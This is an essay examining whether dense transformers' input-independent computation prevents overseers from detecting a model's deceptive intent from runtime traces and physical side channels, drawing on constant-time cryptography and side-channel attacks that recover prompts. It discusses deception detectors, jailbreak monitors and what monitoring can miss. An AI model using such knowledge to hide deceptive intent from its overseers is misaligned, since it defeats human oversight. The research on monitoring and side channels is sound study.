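# Whether fixed-shape neural computation rules out detecting a model's intent from its runtime behavior

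## The question and the argument behind it

Each step a language model runs takes a certain time, reads certain parts of memory and draws a certain amount of power. A person can record all this without seeing what the model reads or writes. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes how an auditor might use such records to tell what kind of work an AI chip is doing. It is harder to know whether they could also show what a model intends, and above all whether it is trying to deceive someone. A simple argument that they cannot starts from the fact that a dense transformer, a standard design that uses all its layers for every piece of text, does nearly the same arithmetic in the same order whatever the text means.

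Suppose someone asks a model twice for the capital of a country. The first time it names the right city, and the second time it names a wrong one to mislead the person asking. The prompts are the same length, and so are the answers. An engineer has a full record of the machine's activity in both runs but cannot see the prompts or answers. Could the engineer tell from that record which answer was the lie?

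Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, compared a similar pair of runs. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, about 20 geography facts, once directly and once inside a roleplay that called for a false answer. Nyoma padded the direct prompts with filler so that both versions had the same number of tokens. A single score identified the lie for all 20 facts, but Nyoma computed it from the numbers inside the network, which the engineer does not have. The model also lied because the prompt called for it, so the score may partly reflect a difference between two kinds of prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use "strategic deception" more narrowly, for a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome.

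### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes them one at a time, and Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that it cannot start on the next token before it has finished the current one. The model's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are intermediate numbers that it computes afresh for each input. A forward pass is one run of the model, from input tokens to a score for every possible next token.

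Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, follow a forward pass through LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. The program first looks up a list of numbers that stands for the newest token. Sixteen layers then transform the list in turn. Each layer, as *DUAL-BLADE* (2026) describes the general design, has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result further. What comes out after the last layer is a hidden state *h* of 2,048 activations. The program multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary:

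*z* = *Wh*

The entries of *z* are the scores, which the software turns into probabilities to pick the next token. Computing the scores takes about 263 million multiplications (128,256 × 2,048), whether the next token belongs to the right city or the wrong one.

A language model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in what ACM Queue describes as a single, highly parallel step and produces the first new token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back in as the next input, until it generates a special end token or reaches a maximum length.

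Decode would be very wasteful if the machine had to process the whole text again for every new token. To avoid this it keeps some of its earlier work. For each token, the attention part computes three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the machine stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

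*M* = 2 × *L* × *ℓ* × *d* × (*k* / *a*) × *b*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* the number of tokens so far, *d* the width of the hidden state and *b* the number of bytes per stored number. Attention runs in several parallel copies, called heads, and *k* / *a* is the number of key-value heads divided by the total number of heads. Everything in the formula except *ℓ* comes from the model and its settings. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the cache at 500 KB per token. A thousand tokens therefore take up about 500 MB, and it makes no difference whether they are a recipe or a lie.

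The phases are easy to see from outside. Alhalawani's group held a magnetic probe near the processor of a Raspberry Pi and saw one large block of activity for prefill, then four repeating blocks for decode, for five output tokens in total. Within the block for a single token, they could pick out the initial lookup, the sixteen layers and the final multiplication. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that on server hardware, prefill mostly keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode spends much of its time rereading the weights and the KV cache from memory. *HAWK* (2026) reports that one typical decode operation used about 35% of the capacity of a graphics processor's matrix units and 62% of the capacity of its memory.

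On a graphics processor (GPU), a forward pass is a long series of kernels, which NVIDIA's *CUDA Cpp Programming Guide Subset printout* defines as functions that many threads execute in parallel. A kernel that multiplies matrices cuts them into tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads. According to *CoRun* (2026), the choice of tiles depends on the shape of the input. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, so the tiling for one person's token can depend on other users' requests. A change in tiling changes the order in which the kernel adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The engineer's two records may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to either text.

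### Side channels

A side channel is any observable effect of a computation, other than its intended output, that carries information about its data. For language models, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) lists timing, memory use and patterns of input and output. If a program takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, an attacker who times it precisely can learn something about the key. Cryptographers have long prevented this by writing constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and instruction timings do not depend on secrets. A related term is data-oblivious. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation oblivious if its pattern of memory accesses depends only on public facts such as the length of the input. Nobody designed the dense transformer to hide anything, but if it has this property, a person monitoring the model is in the same position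 as an attacker observing constant-time code.

Most side-channel research concerns attackers who want a user's secrets. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), for instance, asks whether a program on one GPU can detect from timing alone that a model on another GPU has refused a request. An overseer would use the same kind of signal to learn about the model instead of the user. The research supporting this use is limited in places. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, notes that token generation produces a predictable series of memory accesses, and that nobody has systematically studied how much information a transformer leaks when it runs inside such hardware.

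### Three senses of "runtime behavior"

Writers use "runtime behavior" for quite different things, and a result about one of them may say nothing about the others.

Runtime behavior, in the sense that matters most here, means the runtime trace and physical signals. The runtime trace records a computation's operations, memory addresses and timing, but not the numbers it computed. Physical signals are measurements of the hardware while it computes, such as power draw or electromagnetic emission. Some of this information is telemetry, which comes from the machine's own sensors and counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that an operator who controls both the hardware and the software could forge telemetry. An auditor's own probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to the machine.

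"Runtime" can also refer to a model's activations. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) call their detector a runtime monitor in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. It measures how much the hidden state changes from each layer to the next while the model processes a prompt, compares the result with 200 ordinary examples, and blocks the answer if the pattern looks unusual. It caught between 92% and 100% of one family of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It uses no timing or power data and needs access to the hidden states. The same is true of the detectors in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), which the paper compares to a car's "check engine" light.

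Finally, runtime behavior can mean what the model writes and does. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes methods in which a second model cross-examines the first, or in which researchers ask the same question in several equivalent ways and look for conflicting answers. Other methods examine the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The survey reports that this works well for detecting subtle sabotage but is worse than reading the final output at catching obvious deception.

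The argument from fixed-shape computation is about the trace and the physical signals. An honest answer and a lie still differ as text, and they differ in their activations because a change in the scores *z* requires a change in the hidden state *h*. The essay *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* distinguishes an intentional level of description (what a system believes and wants) from an algorithmic level (how it carries out a task) and a hardware level (the physical parts that do the work). It treats the link between the first two as a major open problem even for researchers who can read every activation. Someone who has only the trace starts at the hardware level, one level further from intent.

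### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A dense transformer performs the same operations at the same memory addresses for every input of a given length.
2. What an observer records depends only on those operations and addresses.
3. So the record is the same whatever the input means.
4. The values that a model computes carry what it intends.
5. So the record cannot reveal the model's intent.

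Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are conclusions. In symbols, let *n* be the length, *T* the trace, *R* the record and *I* the intent. Premise 1 says that *T* = *f*(*n*), and premise 2 that *R* = *g*(*T*), perhaps with some noise that has nothing to do with the text. It follows that

P(*I* | *R*, *n*) = P(*I* | *n*)

so a person who already knows the length learns nothing more about intent from the record. The first two premises are enough for this. Premise 4 adds an explanation of where the difference between the honest run and the deceptive one has gone: it lies in numbers that the record leaves out.

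Premise 1 predates today's language models. *PREMA* (2019), a work on scheduling jobs for AI chips, calls the computation and memory access of a network's layers "highly deterministic". Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) go further in *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, saying that running a neural network involves no conditional branches, only a predefined sequence of operations. They ran ResNet50, an image-recognition network, 11 million times on random inputs, and the 99.99th-percentile running time was within 0.03% of the median. But they ran it alone on its GPU, and ResNet50 makes only one pass over an image of fixed size, while a language model makes a new pass for every token it generates. For networks that produce sequences, the number of steps depends on the input, so *PREMA* had to predict it separately.

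Privacy engineers deliberately build systems that satisfy the first three steps. *DegreeSpar* (2026) describes a way to run a transformer on a client's data while keeping the data hidden. To save computation, the system drops the less important tokens at each layer. Which tokens it drops depends on the text and stays secret, but the number it keeps is public and the same for every input, so the visible shape of the computation never changes. That number must be fixed in advance because, if it depended on the text, the shape would reveal information about the text.

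Each premise could fail. Premise 1 fails if the data determine how much of the network runs, as they do in eight of the eleven speed-up methods that Carlini and Nasr compared. It also fails if the data determine how many pieces the program cuts its input into, as in the image-reading models that Hadad (2026) examined in *Shape and Substance*. Premise 2 fails if the measuring instrument also picks up the numbers being processed, for instance because a chip draws more power when it multiplies some values than others. Premise 4 fails if intent is a pattern in what the model does over many passes and in different situations, rather than something its computed values carry.

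The last step also assumes that length is unrelated to intent. The capital city example stipulated that the two runs had equal lengths. In ordinary use, the model's output determines when an answer ends, and a lie may well be longer or shorter than the truth.

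## What data-oblivious means in cryptography

Under premise 1 of the argument, a dense transformer is data-oblivious, a property cryptographers have been trying to build into their programs for about thirty years. They have defined the property exactly, and many programs that seemed to have it turned out not to.

The effort goes back to 1996, when Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that careful timing may be enough to recover a private key. The standard example, which Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte describe in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, is a method of raising a number *x* to a secret power *k*. For each binary digit of *k*, the program squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by *x*. A 1 therefore takes longer than a 0, so the durations of the steps reveal the key. The fix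 is to multiply every time and discard the product when the digit is 0. This is slower. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) put the simple method at an average of 1.5 multiplications per digit and one fixed-path method at 3.

### A branch and a selection

Yu, Hsiung and colleagues, in *Data Oblivious ISA Extensions for Side Channel-Resistant and High Performance Computing*, a paper from the NDSS security conference of 2019, give a smaller example. A program has to fetch one of two numbers from memory, and a secret bit *s* decides which. The obvious way is to branch:

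```
x = 0
if s = 1: x = 64
z = Memory[x]
```

The data-oblivious way is to fetch both numbers and then select one:

```
a = Memory[0]
b = Memory[64]
z = a + s × (b − a)
```

Yu's group makes the selection with an instruction called a conditional move, but ordinary arithmetic can do the same job. The expression *a* + *s*(*b* − *a*) equals *a* when *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1. If address 0 holds 7 and address 64 holds 12, both programs return 7 for *s* = 0 and 12 for *s* = 1.

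In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) record a program's trace by logging an event each time the program reads an address, writes to an address or resolves a branch. The trace omits the values read and written. It also doesn't need to list the sequence of operations, because anyone who has the program and the branch outcomes can reconstruct it.

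| Program | Trace when *s* = 0 | Trace when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | branch not taken, read 0 | branch taken, read 64 |
| Selecting | read 0, read 64 | read 0, read 64 |

Either event in the branching program's trace reveals the secret. The selecting program's two traces are identical, although the secret affects its result just as much as it affects the branching program's. Its two runs differ only in their numbers, since the machine multiplies 5 by 0 in one and by 1 in the other.

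### The rules and the definition

*Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) sets out three rules that programmers typically follow when writing constant-time code: no secret-dependent branches, no secret-dependent memory addresses, and no variable-time arithmetic on secret data.

The first rule deals with the problem in the power calculation, where one path is longer than the other. The second exists because of caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A read takes less time if the data are already in the cache, so the time depends on which addresses the program used before, and other programs that share the cache can detect the effects. For the third, *SoK* (Brumley, 2026) gives the example of older 32-bit ARM chips on which a multiplication took between two and five clock cycles, depending on how many leading zero bytes one of the numbers had. The selecting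 program above multiplies by a secret, so it follows the third rule only on a chip where that multiplication always takes the same time.

The formal definition replaces the rules with a comparison between runs. Let *x* stand for a program's public inputs, *s* for its secret ones, and *T*(*x*, *s*) for the trace that they produce. The program is data-oblivious if, for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′,

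*T*(*x*, *s*) = *T*(*x*, *s*′)

Equivalently, the whole trace is some function *f* of the public inputs alone, so *T*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*). Conoly's group illustrates this with a program that takes a username, which may leak, and a passphrase, which may not. The same *f* must work for every passphrase. If *f* could change with the passphrase, the condition would rule out nothing, because *f* could simply return the passphrase. Premise 1, *T* = *f*(*n*), is this definition with the length *n* as the only public input.

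Under this definition, the programmer decides what is public. Intel's guidelines show how this choice affects the code, using a function that compares a stored password with a guess. The simplest version stops at the first character that differs, so its running time depends on how many characters match before that point. A better version always continues to the end of the shorter string, which hides where the strings differ but still reveals the password's length. If the length is also secret, the caller has to pad both strings to a common size.

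The definition comes from an older idea in computer security called noninterference. *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language* (Clark, Hunt and Malacaria, 2007) divides a program's variables into high ones, which are confidential, and low ones, which an attacker can examine before and after the run. The program is noninterfering if any two runs that start with the same low values also end with the same low values. Conoly and colleagues extend this to constant time by treating the trace as another public output. Barthe's group calls the resulting property observational non-interference.

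Only the trace has to be independent of the secret, so the ordinary output can still reveal it. The selecting program returns 7 or 12, and anyone who reads the result and knows what the memory holds can tell what *s* was. A program could even print its secret and still be data-oblivious, provided its trace was the same for every secret.

### What an observer can learn

Information theory turns equal traces into a statement about what an observer can find out. Write *S*, *T* and *X* for the secret, the trace and the public inputs, now treated as random quantities. The conditional mutual information *I*(*S*; *T* | *X*) is the number of bits by which seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the secret, for someone who already has the public inputs. It equals

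*I*(*S*; *T* | *X*) = *H*(*T* | *X*) − *H*(*T* | *S*, *X*)

where *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits. If the program is deterministic, the inputs fix the trace, so the last term is zero and only *H*(*T* | *X*) remains. In the branching program, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the public inputs leave two equally likely traces. That makes one bit, which is the whole secret. In the selecting program there is only one possible trace, so

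*I*(*S*; *T* | *X*) = 0

Clark and colleagues prove that a deterministic program is noninterfering exactly when this quantity is zero, as long as every combination of inputs has some chance of occurring. They credit Jonathan Millen with the first result of this kind. Their analysis covers ordinary outputs and leaves out running time, but the same proof applies if the trace is counted as an output.

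Leaks also vary in size. Clark's group considers an attacker who knows that a password is one of eight equally likely words, an uncertainty of three bits, and who may try one guess. Learning whether the guess was right gives the attacker just over 0.54 bits on average. A program that is not quite data-oblivious may leak a great deal about its secrets or almost nothing, and finding out which requires calculating or measuring the leak.

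An observer rarely has the trace itself. What the observer has is a record *R*, such as a series of timings with some noise in it. The data-processing inequality says that if *R* depends on the secret only through the trace, then

*I*(*S*; *R* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *T* | *X*)

This is because anyone who had the trace could produce such a record from it by applying the same processing and adding the same kind of noise, so the record cannot contain more information about the secret than the trace does. For a data-oblivious program the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too. No statistical method can change this, including a neural network trained on millions of records. Averaging over many runs removes noise, but every trace is still *f*(*x*) for some public *x*, so the average reveals nothing about the secret.

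This is the formula from the first section, P(*I* | *R*, *n*) = P(*I* | *n*), with intent as the secret and length as the public input. The inequality applies only if the record depends on the secret solely through the trace, a condition that Premise 2 supplies. The result is also zero only for someone who already knows *X*, here the length.

### Leakage models

The zero holds for the trace as defined by a leakage model, and Barthe and colleagues list several such models. In the weakest, the observer sees only how many steps a program takes. In the program counter model, the observer sees how each branch turns out, and in the memory obliviousness model, which addresses the program uses. In the constant-time model, the observer sees both branches and addresses. A stricter model adds the size of the numbers used by certain instructions, such as division.

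A program can pass one model and fail the next. Take a third version of the small example, which computes the address directly:

```
z = Memory[64 × s]
```

It has no branch and always takes the same number of steps, so it is secure in the first two models. It is not secure in the others, because the secret determines whether the address is 0 or 64.

Cryptographers once considered code like this safe. Brumley explains that researchers formalized the program counter model in 2004 and 2005 to reflect practice on smart cards and other small devices, whose processors had no caches and took equally long to read any address. Many versions of AES, a widely used cipher, looked up values in tables at secret positions. When people moved such code to larger processors, attackers recovered keys from the cache's effect on timing. In an example from Intel's guidelines, an AES table of 256 bytes fills four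 cache lines, the blocks in which a cache stores data. An attacker who sees which line the program used learns two bits of information about part of the key, or six bits if they can see which four-byte word it used.

In 2005 Intel contributed code to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. As a compromise, the code let a secret influence which part of a cache line the program read, but not which line. At the time, nobody had published a way to tell which part was read. Researchers later did this with an attack called CacheBleed and recovered a private key from the code. Brumley compares the main models of the past two decades and finds that attackers eventually exploited every relaxation of the constant-time rules.

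The leakage models in use today still differ. Since 2019, OpenSSL's security policy has excluded attacks by programs on the same physical machine and physical attacks such as power analysis. Yu's group, whose leakage model is among the most demanding, explicitly excludes power and electromagnetic measurements. A claim that a program is constant-time is therefore incomplete without a description of who is observing it and what they can see. The same is true of a claim that a language model's trace hides its intent.

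### Compilers and chips

A proof about source code may not hold for the program that runs, because a compiler first translates the source, written in a language such as C, into machine instructions. Barthe's group shows a selection written with bit operations to avoid branching, which version 5.0 of the clang compiler turned back into a branch. Pornin (2025), in *Constant-Time Code*, gives a similar example using a copying function from BearSSL, a cryptographic library. The function's selection method worked when the library appeared around 2015, but Clang 18 recognizes it as a test for zero and produces a branch that skips the copying. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, investigated how compiler optimizations defeat such protections in cryptographic libraries. Bernstein (2025), in *The cryptoint library*, offers replacement functions designed to withstand these optimizations.

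Pornin thinks the effort is doomed in general. Compilers and processors owe much of their speed to shortcuts that depend on the data, and most of their users want more such shortcuts. But for particular programs, engineers can ensure that constant-time source code compiles to constant-time machine code. Conoly and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that their compiler preserves the constant-time property from a C-like language down to machine instructions. The proof does not cover the processor that runs those instructions.

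The chip matters because the same instruction can behave differently on different hardware. Yu, Hsiung and colleagues point out in *Creating Foundations for Secure Microarchitectures with Data-Oblivious ISA Extensions* that one processor might do an addition in a single cycle, while another might work bit by bit and skip runs of zeros to save time. The KyberSlash attack exploited timing differences in many implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. These implementations divided a secret number by a small public constant. Their programmers expected compilers to replace the division with a multiplication, but some compilers kept it, and on many processors division takes longer for some numbers than for others. These timing differences were enough to recover private keys.

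Processor manufacturers have begun to guarantee that certain instructions take the same time whatever the data. In 2022 Intel introduced a mode that does this for a listed set of instructions, and promised that it would hold on future processors too. Arm has a similar mode, and the open RISC-V standard has a similar list. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found that Arm had removed instructions from its list several times, which defeats much of the list's purpose. They also checked 44 implementations in Libjade, a library whose developers had already taken great care over timing, and found that only 19 kept to Intel's list when handling secrets. Changing the others to comply could make them much slower. For one implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, the time to produce 16 kilobytes rose from 97,222 cycles to 161,288. Even for code that complies, Intel's guarantee does not cover power, heat or clock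 frequency, and the length of a cycle can depend on the data.

### An instruction set with security built in

Yu and colleagues wanted to move this guarantee into the instruction set, the specification of the operations a processor offers to programmers. Their 2019 paper lists eleven ways in which hardware could undermine data-oblivious code. Some were already in use, and others were proposals that manufacturers might adopt. With silent stores, for instance, the processor skips a write if the memory already holds the same value. With cache compression, the space data take up depends on their values. Such optimizations can defeat oblivious code however it is written, because they depend on the values being processed.

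Speculative execution causes a less obvious problem. Modern processors predict the outcome of a branch and run ahead, then undo the work if the prediction was wrong. For example, a program might decrypt a message in a fixed number of rounds and then use the result as a memory address. The number of rounds is public, so the program is data-oblivious in theory. But the processor may wrongly predict that the loop has finished and use a half-decrypted value as an address before it detects the mistake. That value can help an attacker work out the key.

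In the design that Yu's group proposes, the hardware labels every word of data as Public or Confidential and passes the labels on as it computes. The specification also marks each input to each instruction as Safe or Unsafe. The inputs to an addition are Safe, while the condition of a branch and the address of an ordinary read are Unsafe. Any input accepts Public data at full speed. If Confidential data reach a Safe input, the chip's designers must ensure, by any means they choose, that nothing observable depends on the data's value. If Confidential data reach an Unsafe input, the processor stops the instruction before it executes. The program then continues if the processor had reached that instruction by guessing wrongly, and otherwise ends with an error. A special read instruction accepts a Confidential address, but only within a small reserved area, where the hardware hides which location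 the program used. The selecting program could use this instruction to choose its address first and read once instead of twice.

The leakage model assumes an observer who sees, for every bit of storage on the chip and every clock cycle, whether that bit holds data computed from a secret, but not whether it is a 0 or a 1. The group proved that the design hides secrets from this observer on an abstract model of an advanced processor, assuming the hardware follows the specification. They also built a prototype on BOOM, an open RISC-V design. The additions took up less than 5% of the original processor's area. Existing oblivious programs ran 8.8 times as fast as oblivious code for ordinary machines on small data sets, and 1.7 times as fast on large ones.

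### Reading memory

None of this protects data from someone who can read them directly. While the selecting program runs, *s*, *a* and *b* are all in the machine in plain form. Yu's group therefore assumes separate protection, such as an Intel SGX enclave, which keeps even the operating system from inspecting a program's data. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug made public in 2014, shows the risk of going without such protection. As Brumley recounts, it let outsiders read memory they should not have had access to, and exposed sensitive data from millions of servers. Removing every secret-dependent branch from the library's ciphers would not have helped, because the attackers did not need a trace. Premise 1 likewise does not limit what an overseer with access to a model's activations can learn.

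### Running time, encryption and determinism

Constant-time code need not take a constant time. As Arranz-Olmos and colleagues note, encrypting a long message takes longer than encrypting a short one, which is acceptable because the length is public. Conversely, on a smart card without a cache, the program that reads `Memory[64 × s]` takes equally long for both secrets, but an observer who sees addresses learns *s*. Equal running times are therefore weak evidence that a program is data-oblivious.

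Encryption hides values, whereas data-oblivious code hides the pattern of their use. If the branching program runs inside an enclave, an attacker cannot read its data but may still see which part of memory it touches, and so learn the secret bit. The selecting program on an ordinary machine hides that pattern, but an attacker who can read its memory can read the bit directly. Extra knowledge can also undo encryption but not data-obliviousness. Clark's group considers a secret bit encrypted by combining it with a random key bit, so that the result is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Someone without the key learns nothing about the secret from the result, while someone with the key can recover it completely. By contrast, anyone who has the public inputs to a data-oblivious program could write out its trace in advance, so they learn nothing from seeing it, whatever else they know.

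A deterministic program does the same thing each time it gets the same inputs, but it can still leak secrets, as the branching program does every time it runs. If the selecting program instead tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two addresses to read first, two runs with the same secret may have different traces, but the order of the reads depends only on the coin and reveals nothing about *s*. The definition has to change to cover such programs. It can require every secret to produce the same traces with the same probabilities, instead of requiring equal traces. Yu and colleagues use a slightly looser version, in which no observer with realistic computing power can tell from the traces which secret was used. Conoly's group handles a related case, in which the compiler chooses where to put temporary data, by specifying which of those choices may depend on secrets.

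In the coin-tossing program, the trace has one bit of entropy but shares no information with the secret. Similarly, two records of a language model may differ because of other users' requests in the same batch, so a difference between them does not by itself show a leak. The engineer would need enough runs to show that the difference varies with the content of the answers.

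## How far a dense transformer's forward pass is data-oblivious

Premise 1 is that a dense transformer performs the same operations at the same memory addresses for every input of a given length. This is true of most of the forward pass, because most of it is matrix multiplication. The clearest exception is the first step, when the program looks up each token in a table.

### Matrix multiplication

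The last multiplication in Llama-3.2-1B, the small model from the first section, is a good example. Scoring one token takes one multiply-add for each of the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state. For the whole vocabulary it takes

128,256 × 2,048 = 262,668,288

multiply-adds, and the program repeats them for every token it generates. It cannot leave out the rows of unlikely tokens, because nothing marks a token as unlikely until it has a score. If each weight takes up two bytes, the program reads 525,336,576 bytes of weights, always from the same addresses. If one of the 2,048 activations happens to be zero, ordinary software multiplies it by 128,256 weights anyway.

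The multiplications inside the layers work the same way. *CloakLM* (2026), which describes a defense against the theft of model weights, confirms that the program reads weights in a predictable order. That order and the weights' fixed location in memory help make them an attractive target.

Before large language models became common, researchers who wanted to run other neural networks inside enclaves studied whether memory addresses would reveal the data. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) examined the layers of image-recognition networks in the Torch library. Matrix multiplication made up over 90% of the computation in many networks, and the memory addresses it accessed did not depend on the input. The leaks came from small steps between the multiplications.

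One of these steps was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Torch used a branch for this, so the trace showed which numbers were negative. Grover's group trained a simple classifier on such traces from 10,000 images. Using only the traces, the classifier identified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and the objects in small color photographs with 71%. The networks, which processed the images directly, reached 99% and 79%. The classifier did almost as well because the pattern of zeros in the last layers is closely related to the answer.

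The leak was easy to fix. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small square of an image, and the choice of the most likely class also used branches. Each branch either stored a value or did nothing. The group wrote a tool that found these branches and replaced them with conditional moves, the instruction that Yu's group used for the selecting program. The replacement slowed eleven networks by an average of 17.18%. Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020) solved the same problem on a GPU in *Visor*, a system for analyzing video. The GPU already had an instruction for taking the larger of two numbers without branching.

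Both systems predate today's language models, and neither group tried to prevent timing leaks. But transformers rely on the same kind of multiplication. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for private language-model servers, describes the computation inside transformer blocks as "branch-free".

### Normalization, attention and sampling

Normalization, one of several smaller steps between the multiplications, keeps the numbers in the hidden state from growing too large or too small. In Llama models, the program squares all 2,048 numbers, takes the average, and divides each number by the square root of that average. These steps are the same for every text, but the time a division takes can depend on the numbers, as in the KyberSlash attack.

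The feed-forward part of each layer consists of matrix multiplications with an activation function between them. Llama models use a smooth function instead of ReLU, and the program can apply the same formula to every number.

In attention, a key that matches the current query badly gets a weight close to zero, but the program still reads the value that goes with it. The addresses therefore depend on how many tokens there are and not on which ones matter. The weights come from a function called softmax. If the comparison with token *j* gives the score *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, its weight is

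exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> − *m*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*k*</sub> − *m*)

The number *m* keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the machine to store. Any *m* gives the same weights, because the factor exp(−*m*) cancels. Programs usually set *m* to the highest score, but they process the tokens in blocks, so they use the highest score so far and have to rescale the earlier results when a later block contains a higher one.

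FlashAttention-4, a fast attention program for GPUs, skips some of this work. According to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026), it rescales only if the new maximum exceeds the old one by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the scores arrive in blocks of two. With the scores 2, 1, 5, 3, the maximum rises from 2 to 5 and the program rescales, but with 5, 3, 2, 1, the maximum stays at 5 and it does not. Both inputs have four tokens, but the operations differ, so premise 1 is strictly false for this program.

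This dependence can be avoided. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a version of FlashAttention for training that fixes the softmax shift *m* beforehand and never rescales. The change is meant to increase speed, but it also removes the data-dependent step. It is hard to say how much an observer could learn from the skipped rescaling.

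The last step is to pick a token. If the software always takes the highest score, it can go through the list and store each score that is higher than the best so far. For the scores 1, 2, 3 it stores a value three times, and for 3, 2, 1 only once. Grover's group found this pattern in Torch and removed it with the same conditional move. Many programs instead discard unlikely tokens and pick at random from the rest. One common method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90%, so the size of the set depends on the scores. This step also determines whether the answer ends, and therefore how many forward passes run.

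| Stage | Are the operations the same for every text of a given length? | Are the addresses the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | Yes | No, the token determines the address |
| Normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | Yes, unless the program skips rescaling | Yes |
| Feed-forward layers | Yes, unless the program skips zeros | Yes, unless the program skips zeros |
| Output projection | Yes | Yes |
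| Sampling | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

### The embedding table

A forward pass begins with the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-1B, each row holds 2,048 two-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes, so the row for token *t* begins 4,096 × *t* bytes into the table. This is the program `Memory[64 × s]` from the previous section, with a larger multiplier and a token in place of the secret bit. Anyone who sees the address can work out the token. *LAORAM* (2021) points out that encrypting the table does not prevent this. The lookups reveal the answer as well as the prompt, since the model takes each token it generates as its next input.

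A program can do this lookup obliviously. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *I Know What You Said* that the lookup is a shortcut for multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in the token's position and zeros everywhere else. The full multiplication would read every row, whatever the token. For Llama-3.2-1B, it would add 262,668,288 multiply-adds per token, as many as the output projection takes. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) work on more efficient protection in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*.

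Gao's group tested how much an ordinary program could learn from the lookups. The program ran on the same computer as the model, with no special privileges, and used timing to detect which rows of the table had recently been in the processor's cache. The group tried it on five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. During decode, the lookups came one at a time at very regular intervals, which helped separate them from noise. During prefill, they came almost all at once, so the order of the words in the prompt was lost. The group trained other language models to correct the errors and guess the order.

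The answers they reconstructed were 94.8% similar to the originals, character by character, and the prompts were 82.7% similar. Long prompts were much harder to reconstruct. For one model, with prompts averaging 209 tokens, the similarity fell to 32.2%. The group also reports that its reconstructed prompts were 98.0% similar in meaning, but that measure is lenient. In a separate test, prompts they guessed from the reconstructed answers alone still scored 91.5% on meaning, compared with 96.9% when they also used the lookups from prefill.

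The method worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU. When the model ran on a GPU, it worked on the nine programs that still did the lookup on the CPU. It failed on HuggingFace Transformers, which did the lookup on the GPU, so the CPU's cache did not reveal it. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) also used the CPU's cache to recover the tokens that a model generated.

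Moving the embedding lookup to the GPU does not always hide it. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, detected a GPU's embedding lookups from a program on the main processor of Apple's M1 chip, where the two processors share a cache. They used two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium. In one test, each prompt named one of 1,000 diseases or one of 100 stocks, and they identified the right one 76% to 95% of the time.

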